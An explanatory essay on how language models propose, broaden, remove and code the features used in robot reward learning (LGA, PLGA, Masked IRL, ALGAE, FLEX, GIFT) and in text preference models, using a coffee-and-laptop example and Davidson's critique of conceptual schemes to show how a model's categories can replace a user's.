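# Whose concepts shape value learning when language models propose the features

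## What it means for a language model to choose the features

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to use people's behaviour to work out what they want. That behaviour includes the options they pick, the demonstrations they give and the corrections they make. A value-learning system needs a list of features, the properties of a situation that could matter to someone. It then estimates from the person's behaviour how much each feature matters to them. For a long time engineers wrote the list by hand or trained a neural network to extract it from data. Some newer systems get it from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Such a list reflects a particular way of sorting things into kinds, which may differ from that of the person whose preferences the system is learning.

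A robot is carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk when its owner calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot should clearly steer around the laptop, but it is less clear what else it should avoid. In this example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the FLEX system has OpenAI's GPT-4o broaden "laptop" to "electronics", which is a sensible guess for most owners. But this owner might care about the laptop because her father gave it to her. "Electronics" would then leave out the wooden bowl beside it, which he carved for her, and include the phone on the desk, which belongs to her employer, who would replace it tomorrow.

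| Property to steer around | Laptop | Phone | Wooden bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | yes | no | no |
| Electronics | yes | yes | no |
| Things my father gave me | yes | no | yes |

Her sentence fits every row of the table, because every row includes the laptop. A robot that steers around electronics will detour around a phone she does not care about and carry hot coffee over the bowl.

### Features, weights and noisy choices

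A feature is a named, measurable property of a situation that a learned preference can depend on. For the coffee robot, one feature might be the number of seconds the cup spends within 40 centimetres of an electronic device, and another the length of the trip in seconds. Researchers write the list of feature values for a route as φ (phi). Each feature has a weight, a number saying how much it counts for or against a route, and the list of weights is θ (theta). Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up gives the reward of the route:

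R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this form for a simulated arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person. They mention that a language model may supply the features, and take the list as given.

Suppose the weight on seconds near electronics is −0.5 and the weight on total seconds is −0.1. Route A takes the long way round in 12 seconds and never comes near electronics, so R(A) = −0.1 × 12 = −1.2. Route B cuts straight across in 6 seconds, 4 of them near the laptop, so R(B) = (−0.5 × 4) + (−0.1 × 6) = −2.6, which is 1.4 worse than route A.

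People do not always pick the option they like better. They misjudge distances, get bored, press the wrong button. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, which makes the better option likelier without making it certain:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A difference of 1.4 gives 1/(1 + 0.247), or about 0.80, so the owner picks the long way round four times in five. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, multiply the difference by a "rationality" number β. At β = 3 the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.985, and at β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this model of choice remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from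 human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.

To learn, the robot uses the formula in reverse, inferring the owner's weights from her choices. Suppose −0.5 and zero start out as equally likely values for her weight on electronics. If the weight is zero, she cares only about time and has a 0.35 chance of picking the slow route A. When she picks A once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the weight is −0.5 from 0.50 to 0.69. After three such choices, the probability is 0.92. Learning is simpler if the person never makes mistakes, because each comparison then divides the space of possible weights in two and the learner discards one side, as Jeon and colleagues point out.

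Jeon and colleagues derive this curve as the least committal description of someone who, on average, gets within a fixed margin of the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists among its attractions the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on offer. But if the owner is offered a third route that copies B except for a bend of one centimetre, the formula lowers her chance of picking A from 0.80 to 0.67, though nothing she cares about has changed. To prevent this, somebody has to decide that B and its near copy count as one option, which is already a decision about categories. Random-utility models, which marketing researchers use widely, add noise to the rewards instead and assume the person picks the option with the highest result. These models still calculate rewards from features, so a better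 noise model doesn't correct a wrong feature list.

### What choices cannot teach

In this set-up, the owner's choices affect only the estimate of θ and never change φ. Suppose a robot's only features are seconds near electronics and total seconds. Route C passes over her father's bowl and route D passes beside it. Both take 9 seconds and avoid electronics, so they have the same feature values and the same reward under every possible θ, and the formula gives each a probability of one half. If the owner picks D twenty times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a million trials, anyone watching would guess that she has a reason. But her choices leave the estimate of θ unchanged, because every candidate θ gave them the same low probability. The robot cannot learn the preference "keep away from things my father gave me" from any number of her choices, because its features don't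 distinguish routes that follow it from routes that don't.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Even methods that carefully track uncertainty estimate which of the available hypotheses is right without testing whether any of them is. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but distance to the table is not among the robot's features. They propose estimating β along with θ. If the person's behaviour looks erratic under every θ, the estimate of β falls, which is a warning that the list of features is incomplete. They acknowledge that when the list is long, another feature will often explain the push tolerably well, so the misfit looks like slight noise.

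On a fixed desk, a robot can have a separate feature for every object and group the objects through their weights. Equal weights on laptop and phone make the robot treat them as electronics, and equal weights on laptop and bowl make it treat them as the father's presents. But nobody can recover "laptop" from a feature that only measures closeness to electronics. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) includes this asymmetry in its definition of alignment. People judge a situation through their own representation of it, while the robot interprets those judgements as if they came from the robot's. Alignment is higher the more closely some linear transformation of the robot's features can reproduce the person's, with a penalty for each feature the robot has.

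The penalty discourages long feature lists, which make the learner more likely to fit coincidences and can require thousands of comparisons, more than people will sit through. A list with one feature per object also fails to cover new objects, which matters more here. If a tablet appears on the desk tomorrow, a robot using such a list has no weight for it, while a robot with the feature "electronics" does. A category lets the robot apply a weight to things the person has never been asked about, and a wrong category does its damage when the robot applies the weight to those things.

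### Values and categories

People tend to confuse the values a language model expresses, such as how much importance it gives to family or obedience when asked, with the categories it uses to describe what people value.

The first has a large but fairly unsettled literature. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites evidence that language models lean towards Western values and misrepresent people outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers, finds that the field has under-examined what human values are and whose should count. In terms of the reward formula, much of that debate concerns θ. A questionnaire item such as "How important is it to look after family possessions?" supplies the category, and the respondent gives only a number. A model can give the number typical of some population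 yet never mention "family possessions" when asked what matters on a desk. Survey results about a model's values are therefore weak evidence about its categories. Conversely, people who share a category may weigh it differently, as when two sisters agree that their father's presents are a kind of thing that matters but disagree about how much.

Leaving a feature out has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero, and merging laptop and phone into "electronics" has the same effect as forcing their weights to be equal. Algebraically, then, choosing categories is an indirect way of choosing values. The owner's choices gradually correct a bad starting guess about a weight, as the move from 0.50 to 0.92 showed, but a weight that the feature list has fixed at zero stays at zero whatever she chooses. A mistake in the categories therefore amounts to a judgement about her values that she cannot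 overturn by choosing.

### Whether concepts have to come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems and people must share the concepts with which they understand the world before anyone can even try to align their values. One of their illustrations is a well-known finding from child psychology. A young child who has watched the same amount of juice being poured into a short wide glass and a tall thin one still believes that the tall glass holds more, so a child and an adult may both want equal shares but disagree about what equal shares are. They also cite an image classifier that attached the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving Uber that killed a jaywalking pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes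 the same argument about "state representations" instead of concepts.

The claim that concept alignment comes before value alignment is true almost by definition if "before" refers to logical dependence, because each weight in the reward formula must apply to a feature. The claim is weaker as advice about the order of work. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by several of the same people, infers a simulated traveller's concepts and rewards jointly from the same routes, which hardly suggests finishing work on concepts before starting on rewards.

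Most tasks also don't require fully shared concepts. The child and the adult can settle their disagreement about the juice by letting the child pour and the adult choose, without either giving up their theory of liquids. The coffee robot needs a feature that covers the laptop and the bowl but not the phone, and it can have one without sharing the owner's concept of a father.

### Whorf, Quine and Davidson on conceptual schemes

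Rane and colleagues also suggest, more radically, that two ways of conceiving the world can be incommensurable. Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists both use the word "motion", but the Aristotelians are explaining changes of quality and the Newtonians the mechanics of projectiles, and neither can assess the other's claims by their own standards. Philosophers have discussed this idea for decades using the term "conceptual schemes", which are systems of categories that give form to experience. A famous argument against it is that the idea makes no sense. If that is right, it seems to threaten any inquiry into whose categories a machine has picked up.

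The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that a language first of all classifies and arranges the stream of experience. He thought that observers form the same picture of the universe from the same physical evidence only if their languages are similar or can somehow "be calibrated". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine saw a conceptual scheme as a tool for predicting future experience from past experience, and he worried about how anyone could find out what another person's scheme was. In his example, a linguist visits people whose language nobody has yet translated, sees a rabbit run past, and hears someone say "gavagai". The word may mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing will not settle which.

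The coffee case is similar to this one but easier. If the bowl is on the desk, we can use the owner's behaviour to distinguish "electronics" from "things my father gave me". We can't distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part" by rearranging rabbits, because wherever there is one there is the other. Such extreme doubt is harmless for value learning, because two features that are present in exactly the same situations lead to the same predictions about what a person will choose.

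The argument against conceptual schemes comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He ties schemes to languages, so that people have different schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. He then asks what could show that something is a language if nobody could translate any of it. Defenders of conceptual schemes reply that a language is whatever organises experience, or fits it. Davidson considers these two answers separately.

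Organising requires several things to organise. One can arrange the clothes in a closet, but not the closet itself without its contents. So a language that organises experience must already single out items such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, which makes it very like our own. A theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so an alien scheme that fits experience would be largely true yet untranslatable. But Davidson argues, from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth, that nobody understands what "true" means for a foreign language independently of translation. To state the conditions under which a foreign sentence is true, one has to use a sentence of one's own. The description of an alien scheme therefore has no content. Davidson also notes that Whorf explains Hopi sentences in English to show how much Hopi differs from English.

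If that argument works, it rules out schemes with nothing in common. Davidson then considers schemes that partly overlap. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one of them admires "that handsome yawl". (Both are two-masted boats, distinguished by the position of the smaller mast.) The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what his friend calls a ketch. To interpret him at all, the friend must assume that he is right about most things, a policy Davidson calls charity. The friend can attribute any remaining disagreement either to the speaker's beliefs or to his concepts, and Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can settle which. Davidson therefore rejects partial differences of scheme as well. He also refuses to conclude that all speakers share one scheme, since calling schemes the same makes sense only if calling them different does.

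### What value learning needs from the idea

Wang (2009), one of Davidson's many critics, argues in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* that Davidson refutes only Quine's version of a conceptual scheme, which equates a scheme with a language and the sentences its speakers hold true. Wang also distinguishes radical relativists, who hold that schemes may differ massively and communication may break down completely, from modest ones, who hold that schemes overlap and breakdowns are partial and common. Quine softened his own claim in a 1981 reply, which Wang quotes, saying that where he had spoken of a very alien scheme he would have been content to speak of a language "awkward or baffling to translate".

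Value learning does not require even that much. "Things my father gave me" is plain English, and a language model can paraphrase it, translate it, and write code to measure distance to the objects once somebody supplies the list of presents. But the phrase never got onto the feature list. The difference that matters here is in what a person or a model distinguishes without prompting, and it can exist even when every term on one side has a translation, perhaps a long one, on the other. Davidson leaves room for this. He grants that one language may have a simple predicate that no simple predicate of another matches, and that breakdowns in translation are intelligible when they are local and the rest goes smoothly. In this modest sense, a conceptual scheme is just the system of categories that a person, a group or a model uses to describe a domain.

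A difference this slight might not matter in conversation, where one more sentence can supply a missing distinction. But a reward function receives only a handful of numbers, so a distinction left out of the feature list has no effect on it. The robot can sometimes solve this by asking its owner, but she would have to know that something was missing. A robot that carefully avoids her laptop looks as if it has understood her, so she finds out only when the coffee lands in the bowl.

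Davidson doubts that evidence can settle, in general, whether people have different concepts or different beliefs. Suppose a neighbour keeps coffee away from his phone but not from his laptop. He may not think of the two as one kind of thing, or he may think of them that way but believe that the laptop is waterproof. His choices on this desk are the same either way, and so are the weights that a robot would learn from them. The difference would show if he bought another laptop that he did not believe was waterproof, because he would keep coffee away from it only if he grouped it with the phone. Anyone who reports that a group of people categorises things differently from a language model therefore has to rule out the possibility that they only believe different things about the objects. In a case as small as this one, where so much else is shared, one could tell the neighbour that his laptop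 is not waterproof and see whether he moves the cup.

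## Where the model's categories enter robot reward learning

Six robot-learning systems published between 2024 and October 2026, all from overlapping teams centred on MIT, leave decisions about features to a language model. Most of the papers include their prompts, so readers can see what those decisions are. The model may name a feature, broaden one to cover more objects, remove one, or write the code that measures one. In each case, the model's categories can replace the person's. All six systems used OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and none used a model released in 2026.

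### Removing what seems irrelevant

The earliest system, language-guided abstraction (LGA), removes objects from the robot's view. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to learn a task from a few demonstrations without relying on unrelated objects on the table. LGA turns the camera image into a list of object names, GPT-4 selects the ones relevant to the command, and an image editor blanks out the rest. The robot then learns to copy the demonstrations from the edited images. LGA fits no weights, but blanking out an object in effect gives it a weight of zero.

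GPT-4 makes the selection by answering yes or no about one candidate at a time. The simulated tabletop had 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures, and GPT-4 judged whether the target of the command could have each one. Three of the researchers decided the right answers. For "Bring me something to drink water out of", they accepted a bowl, a container and a pan, but GPT-4 rejected the pan. For a letter with a warm colour on it, they counted brick, magma and tiger textures as warm and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 also accepted dark red and green stripes but rejected red and green stripes, an inconsistency that can easily arise when each colour is judged separately. The researchers' answers have oddities too, such as a list of consonants that leaves out T, which GPT-4 included.

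Peng and colleagues also had 18 people from the MIT community draw up the lists, once from scratch and once starting from GPT-4's answers. The second way was much quicker, and robots trained on the edited lists did about as well as those trained on the unedited ones. GPT-4's answers may have needed little editing, or people may tend to accept answers they are given.

LGA's deletions are final. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the model's judgement more gently. (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for inferring a reward from demonstrations.) Their scene consists of 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of a robot's gripper and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. GPT-4o marks each number j as relevant to the instruction (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and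 penalises the reward function r for changing:

L_mask = average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

Total loss = L_IRL + λ L_mask

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward fits the demonstrations, and λ sets how strongly the model's labels influence the learned reward. The reward here is a neural network, but the linear case shows what the penalty does. Noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes a linear reward by |θⱼ|/2 on average, so the penalty pushes the weight of every "irrelevant" number towards zero. A weight can still stay away from zero if the demonstrations depend strongly enough on that number.

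In simulation, Masked IRL worked better than deleting the irrelevant numbers. Deletion did well when the researchers supplied perfect masks but badly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as demonstrations accumulated. A version with no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well. GPT-4o marked every relevant number, along with some irrelevant ones, when the instruction was clear, but only 91% of the relevant numbers when it was vague, such as "Stay away". Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-5 rewrite the vague instructions using the demonstrations, and its rewrites included the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. The rewrites reduced false alarms but also lowered the share of relevant numbers marked to 88%, which is the more serious error for anyone worried about missing categories.

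Every simulated preference combined five features that the researchers had chosen, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Soft masking can recover a number that the model wrongly marked as irrelevant, but it can't help with the father's bowl, because the bowl's position is not among the 19 numbers.

### Guessing the reason for a detour

A command seldom mentions everything a person cares about. Someone might tell a robot to throw away a can and then steer it around a drill on the floor, though nothing in the command explains the detour. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extended LGA to such cases. Its system, PLGA, looks for two demonstrations that differ noticeably even though LGA reduces both scenes to the same abstraction. GPT-4 then lists hidden preferences that might account for the difference and gives each a probability.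 If one is clearly the most probable, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person.

PLGA checks whether one explanation stands out by calculating the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one explanation dominates and high when several compete. The robot asks when H reaches 1.0. Using natural logarithms, four equally likely explanations give an H of 1.39, so the robot asks. If "avoid electronics" gets 0.85 and three alternatives get 0.05 each, H is 0.59 and the robot doesn't ask.

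GPT-4 wrote the list, and a preference it left out adds nothing to the entropy. The robot could therefore settle on "avoid electronics" without asking the owner of the laptop and the bowl. Peng and colleagues found that entropy was higher for preferences like a favourite food than for general ones like avoiding hot objects. But a list of guesses about a favourite food will be evenly divided, and a personal preference that looks like a common one is harder to catch.

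Peng and colleagues also tried PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot. The demonstrations showed it going around a drill and walking over a shirt. Later it went around a laptop and walked over a pair of trousers. Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned to avoid electronics, the preference they had assumed for the user, but a preference for avoiding hard objects, or expensive ones, would predict the same behaviour.

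Of the six systems, only PLGA had a study in which participants supplied their own preferences. Twelve people aged 18 to 29 said in their own words which foods they liked, which dishes they preferred and what the robot should avoid. They also picked the relevant items from a fixed list of objects and colours, and the researchers used these picks as the right answers. Robots did better when they asked participants than when they guessed. But GPT-4 still had to translate each answer into a set of objects, so its categories also affected how the answers were interpreted. Peng and colleagues mention in a footnote that text from the internet is not a representative sample of human preferences globally.

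### Naming a feature and writing its code

LGA and PLGA choose from features that somebody has already listed. ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, has GPT-4o invent them. The robot starts with too few features, plans the best path it can, and compares this with the path a person demonstrated. GPT-4o receives both paths and a description of the scene, names the one feature that best explains the difference, and writes a program to calculate it. The robot adds the feature to its list, fits the weights to the demonstrations with the noisy-choice model, and plans again. The two steps are:

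φ_new = the likeliest features, given the current weights and the demonstration (GPT-4o's guess)

θ_new = the weights under which the demonstration is likeliest, given φ_new (calculated)

The person's behaviour determines the second line but only narrows the options for the first, because several features usually explain a detour equally well. For those cases, the prompt to GPT-4o includes the instruction "choose the most likely object".

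The loop gives some protection when GPT-4o names the wrong feature. If it names the table when the person was avoiding the laptop, the new path should still look wrong and the loop continues. But in the experiments, the researchers used the true features to judge whether a path looked wrong, and a real robot doesn't have those. The check also passes any feature that reproduces the demonstrated path, so with only a laptop on the desk, it can't distinguish "laptop" from "electronics" or "things my father gave me".

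The usual score in this work is normalised reward, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 is the best. ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 in small grid worlds with changed layouts. With a simulated arm carrying coffee, it scored between 0.53 and 0.93, highest for avoiding the laptop and lowest for keeping clear of a person. On that last task, having GPT-4o supply both the weights and the features scored just as high. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only where the model's prior expectations agree with what the person wants.

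### How FLEX edits a feature list

FLEX, the system from the coffee example, puts naming, broadening, removing and coding into one procedure. It uses GPT-4o throughout and starts from a correction that a person types after watching the robot go wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* sets this up as an application of Bayes' rule. If Φ is the robot's current list of features, ℓ the correction and Φ* the list the person has in mind, then

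P(Φ* | Φ, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | Φ*, Φ) × P(Φ* | Φ)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with the list Φ* would utter this correction. The second is the prior, or how plausible Φ* was before the correction. FLEX assumes a uniform prior, so every list starts out equally plausible. It uses three operations to get a new list from GPT-4o, without calculating any of these probabilities.

ADD comes first. GPT-4o judges whether the current features already capture the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature φ′ and writes code for it:

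Φ_new = Φ ∪ {φ′}

GENERALIZE comes next. GPT-4o writes down the intention behind the correction in a sentence or two, then goes through the features and replaces any that it can widen to fit that intention:

Φ_new = (Φ without φᵢ) ∪ {wider version of φᵢ}

In the last step, MASK, GPT-4o labels each feature in turn, with a 1 if the robot needs it to calculate the reward and a 0 if not. FLEX then drops the features labeled 0.

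GENERALIZE runs after ADD because it has to include whatever ADD has just added, and MASK runs after both because it should evaluate the features in their final form. FLEX uses the correction only as evidence about features. If someone says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX does not use what this implies about the weight.

### One correction, many groupings

The model's categories enter most plainly in GENERALIZE. Someone worried about electronics is about as likely to say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" as someone worried about her father's presents, so Bayes' rule with a uniform prior would leave the two groupings roughly tied. FLEX returns only one, so GPT-4o has to choose between them, and its choice of "electronics" comes from its training and its prompt. In effect, the robot uses GPT-4o's prior instead of the uniform prior in the equation.

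The prompt also limits GPT-4o by restricting GENERALIZE to properties that someone has already listed for the objects in the scene. In the example description, the laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic", and the bowl is "wooden", "lightweight", "round" and "dishware". "Metal" and "electronic" pick out the same two objects, and would differ only if the scene included something like a steel spoon. No property covers the laptop and the bowl but not the phone. The people who described the desk didn't include the owner's category, so GPT-4o couldn't choose it, whatever her sentence said.

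The kitchen scenes in which the designers tested FLEX show how the choice works. The correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the stove has four listed properties besides its name:

| Property | Stove | Kettle | Fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat source | yes | yes | no |
| Metal | yes | no | no |
| Stationary | yes | no | yes |
| Appliance | yes | yes | yes |

All four groupings include the stove, but hardly anyone would pick a wrong one, because "burn" clearly suggests heat. "Spill" similarly suggests electronics. The designers chose corrections whose wording reveals the reason. Nothing in the owner's sentence indicates her own reason, which is that the laptop was a present.

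The feature "electronics" suits most owners, but a bad generalisation is hard to undo because none of the three operations narrows a feature. Suppose the owner says, "You needn't avoid the phone." MASK could drop "electronics", but that would leave the laptop unprotected. ADD could introduce a separate phone feature whose weight cancels the unwanted part, but its prompt tells GPT-4o to add nothing if existing features already cover the objects mentioned, and "electronics" covers the phone. Even if ADD brought back a "laptop" feature, GENERALIZE, which runs next, might widen it again.

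A subtler choice is how the code combines objects in the same category. The example feature in FLEX's prompt to GPT-4o measures how far the robot's hand has come inside a 40-centimetre margin around an object at each moment, adds this up over the trip, and averages the result over all the objects in the category. Suppose the cup spends four time steps 10 centimetres from the laptop. A "laptop" feature gives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the feature becomes "electronics" and a phone lies out of range at the far end of the desk, the same pass counts as 0.6, and with two more devices out of range it counts as 0.3. At a fixed weight, each added device therefore lowers the penalty for carrying coffee past any one of them. Refitting the weight to new demonstrations would compensate on this desk, but not on a desk with a different number of devices.

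### What the FLEX experiments tested

The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with either a kitchen or a landscape of lava, swamp and meadow. Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three operations. The comparisons were ALGAE, which only adds features, a system that lists everything and then masks, and a single request to GPT-4o for a complete new list. The scores are normalised rewards, and the starting features are those of the kitchen version:

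| Edits needed | Starting features | FLEX | ALGAE | List and mask | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | goal, stove | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | goal, stove, fridge | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalize | goal, fridge | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | goal, fridge | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalize | goal, stove, fridge | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
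| All three | goal, fridge | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX clearly beats the alternatives at recovering the features its designers had in mind, and its only score below 0.99 is for generalising alone. Three of the scenarios start from the same features, "goal" and "fridge", and use the same sentence about the stove, but the robot is expected to end up with "heat source" in two of them and "stove" in the third. The scene description, which GPT-4o also receives, may distinguish them.

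In 105 trials of each operation, the edit was wrong in 8.6% of trials for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK. An edit counted as wrong if it differed from the one the designers expected, so the GENERALIZE figure measures how often GPT-4o disagreed with the designers about how to group stoves and kettles. The rate could be far higher for people whose groupings differ from the designers'.

The second experiment gave a simulated arm a series of five corrections. In one version, the arm carries coffee. The user first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop then appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. Next, the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone lies against the laptop. A robot avoiding only laptops also stays clear of the phone, so the user sees nothing wrong. In the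 fifth, the laptop is gone, the robot heads for the phone, and the user objects. In two parallel versions, the arm carried a lit candle past tissues and paper towels, and a bowling ball past a wineglass and a plate.

The FLEX paper uses the fourth stage to point out that good behaviour can hide bad features. It can hide features that are too broad as well as ones that are too narrow. FLEX reached high scores on all five stages after one or two corrections, before the user had mentioned the phone. It did so by assuming that someone who protects a laptop also protects phones, which was true only because the simulated user was built that way. FLEX would have made the same assumption just as early for an owner who didn't care about her phone.

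For the third experiment, the researchers recruited six women and six men from a university pool. Each participant completed a five-stage sequence with FLEX, with ALGAE and with the list-and-mask system. They watched the robot's path next to an ideal path and typed corrections until the two matched. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for task performance, for understanding their intent and for not disturbing things they hadn't asked it to change. They rated FLEX significantly above the list-and-mask system only for understanding their intent. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

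These participants taught the robot preferences that the researchers had defined in advance, such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee, and the researchers calculated the ideal path from each preference. The study shows that FLEX works despite differences in how people phrase a correction, but it doesn't test differences in how people group objects, because someone who would never have grouped a phone with a laptop still had to type whatever would make the robot avoid both. A single university pool would also be a poor sample for studying differences in grouping.

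FLEX's designers say its reliance on GPT-4o's common sense works for widely held preferences but "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" ones. A newer model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as the wrong edits in the kitchen. But it would face the same tie between electronics and presents, and could only do better by asking or by knowing more about the owner.

### Treating new objects as old ones

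A robot can also apply a category without changing its feature list. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that learns a reward from demonstrations with one set of objects and then keeps that reward fixed. When new objects appear, GPT-4o matches each to an old object that plays the same role, or labels it a "distractor". If a person has packed a paintbrush, the robot packs modelling clay by scoring it as if it were a paintbrush.

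The matching depends on an intention that GPT-4o first infers by comparing the demonstrations with paths the person did not prefer. Under "pack art supplies", a paintbrush goes with clay and a sketchbook. Under "set aside painting supplies", it goes with watercolours and an easel, but not with the clay or the sketchbook. Somebody who packs a single paintbrush may have either in mind. The prompt pushes GPT-4o towards the wider kind of answer with an instruction to "avoid referencing the objects and instead focus on their categories", for example by writing "sharp objects near fruit" where the data shows scalpels and peaches. A second prompt has GPT-4o sort the objects into groups and put each object in only one, so a laptop can be grouped as a piece of electronics or as a present from someone's father, but not both.

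With more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted the preferred path about 20% better than the next-best method when packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and about 7% better in two simpler tasks. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by GPT-4o's judgement without an inferred intention. The test set included objects that could be grouped in more than one way, such as a metal paintbrush and a screwdriver, and GIFT handled these well once the demonstrations indicated the right intention. But the researchers defined the right intentions. When the task was to store valuables, they counted a MacBook as valuable but not a paper ring, though a parent might value a ring their child had folded.

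Amin and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that the matching cannot distort the reward very much:

|reward with matching − reward without| ≤ L × Σ (1 − K)

K is the similarity between a new state and the old state it stands for, from 0 to 1, and L is the most that the reward can change per unit of dissimilarity. The sum runs over the steps of the path. K is GPT-4o's judgement of similarity, and in practice it is either 0 or 1. If GPT-4o matches the phone to the laptop, K is 1 and the bound implies zero error. This follows only from the proof's assumption that things GPT-4o treats as alike have nearly equal rewards. Both rewards on the left belong to the robot, so the bound does not limit how far either is from what the owner wants.

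GIFT repeats the matching ten times and keeps the most common answer, which removes random errors but not a consistent tendency toward one grouping. Amin and colleagues list several remaining problems: GPT-4o varies unpredictably in how general an intention it infers, the system returns an answer even when it is uncertain, and the model may amplify biases in its training data.

### Where to look in such a system

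Each kind of decision calls for a different test, because a scene that exposes a bad grouping may not expose a bad formula.

| Entry point | Systems | A scene that would expose a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | PLGA, ALGAE, FLEX, GIFT | Two candidate explanations, such as "hard" and "electronic", call for different paths |
| Broadening | FLEX, GIFT | The original object is gone and only a supposedly similar one remains |
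| Removing | LGA, PLGA, Masked IRL, FLEX | The best path depends on the removed object or feature |
| Coding | ALGAE, FLEX | The path stays the same while the number of objects in the category changes |

Testing the language model alone would miss the influence of its inputs. LGA and PLGA failed on the Spot robot mostly because a separate captioning program had detected an object without describing it properly. FLEX used a hand-typed list of properties. An auditor therefore needs the scene descriptions as well as the prompts and generated code, and should first check whether the description contains any words the model could have used to build the person's category.

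## Where the model's categories enter preference models and rubrics for text

Chatbot developers also infer preferences from choices, usually between two answers to the same question. The features now describe text: how long an answer is, whether it uses bullet points, whether it tells the reader to see a doctor. The noisy-choice formula works as it did for the coffee robot, and fitting its weights is known as logistic regression. Instead of using explicit features, most developers train a reward model, a neural network that turns an answer into a score. Reward models predict choices fairly well, but it is hard to tell which properties of an answer raise the score.

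Researchers who want readable features get them from language models in three main ways, which leave different decisions to the model:

| Method | Who finds the differences that matter | Who puts them into words | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming concepts from pairs of answers | Language model | Language model | People, by choosing |
| Labelling statistical directions | A statistical procedure | Language model | People, by choosing |
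| Writing a rubric | Language model, often before any answer exists | Language model | Usually the language model |

### Naming concepts from pairs of answers

Suppose someone asks for a condolence letter and gets two drafts, one that recalls a fishing trip with the dead man and one that offers general sympathy. They prefer the first, which is more specific and more personal, and also happens to be shorter. To explain the choice, a language model has to pick a name for the difference, as GPT-4o did for the detour around the laptop.

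*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) uses Gemini-1.5-Pro to automate both proposing concepts and scoring answers on them. The model reads batches of similar questions with the chosen and rejected answers, and proposes concepts that might explain the choices. To merge duplicates, a program flags concepts that share a word stem, such as "relevance to user query" and "relevancy", and Gemini checks whether they mean the same thing. If they do, the more common one stays. Gemini then defines each remaining concept, picks the ones that matter for each question, and scores the two answers on those. It either marks which answer fits the concept better (1, −1 or 0) or rates both from 1 to 7, in which case the program subtracts one rating from the other.

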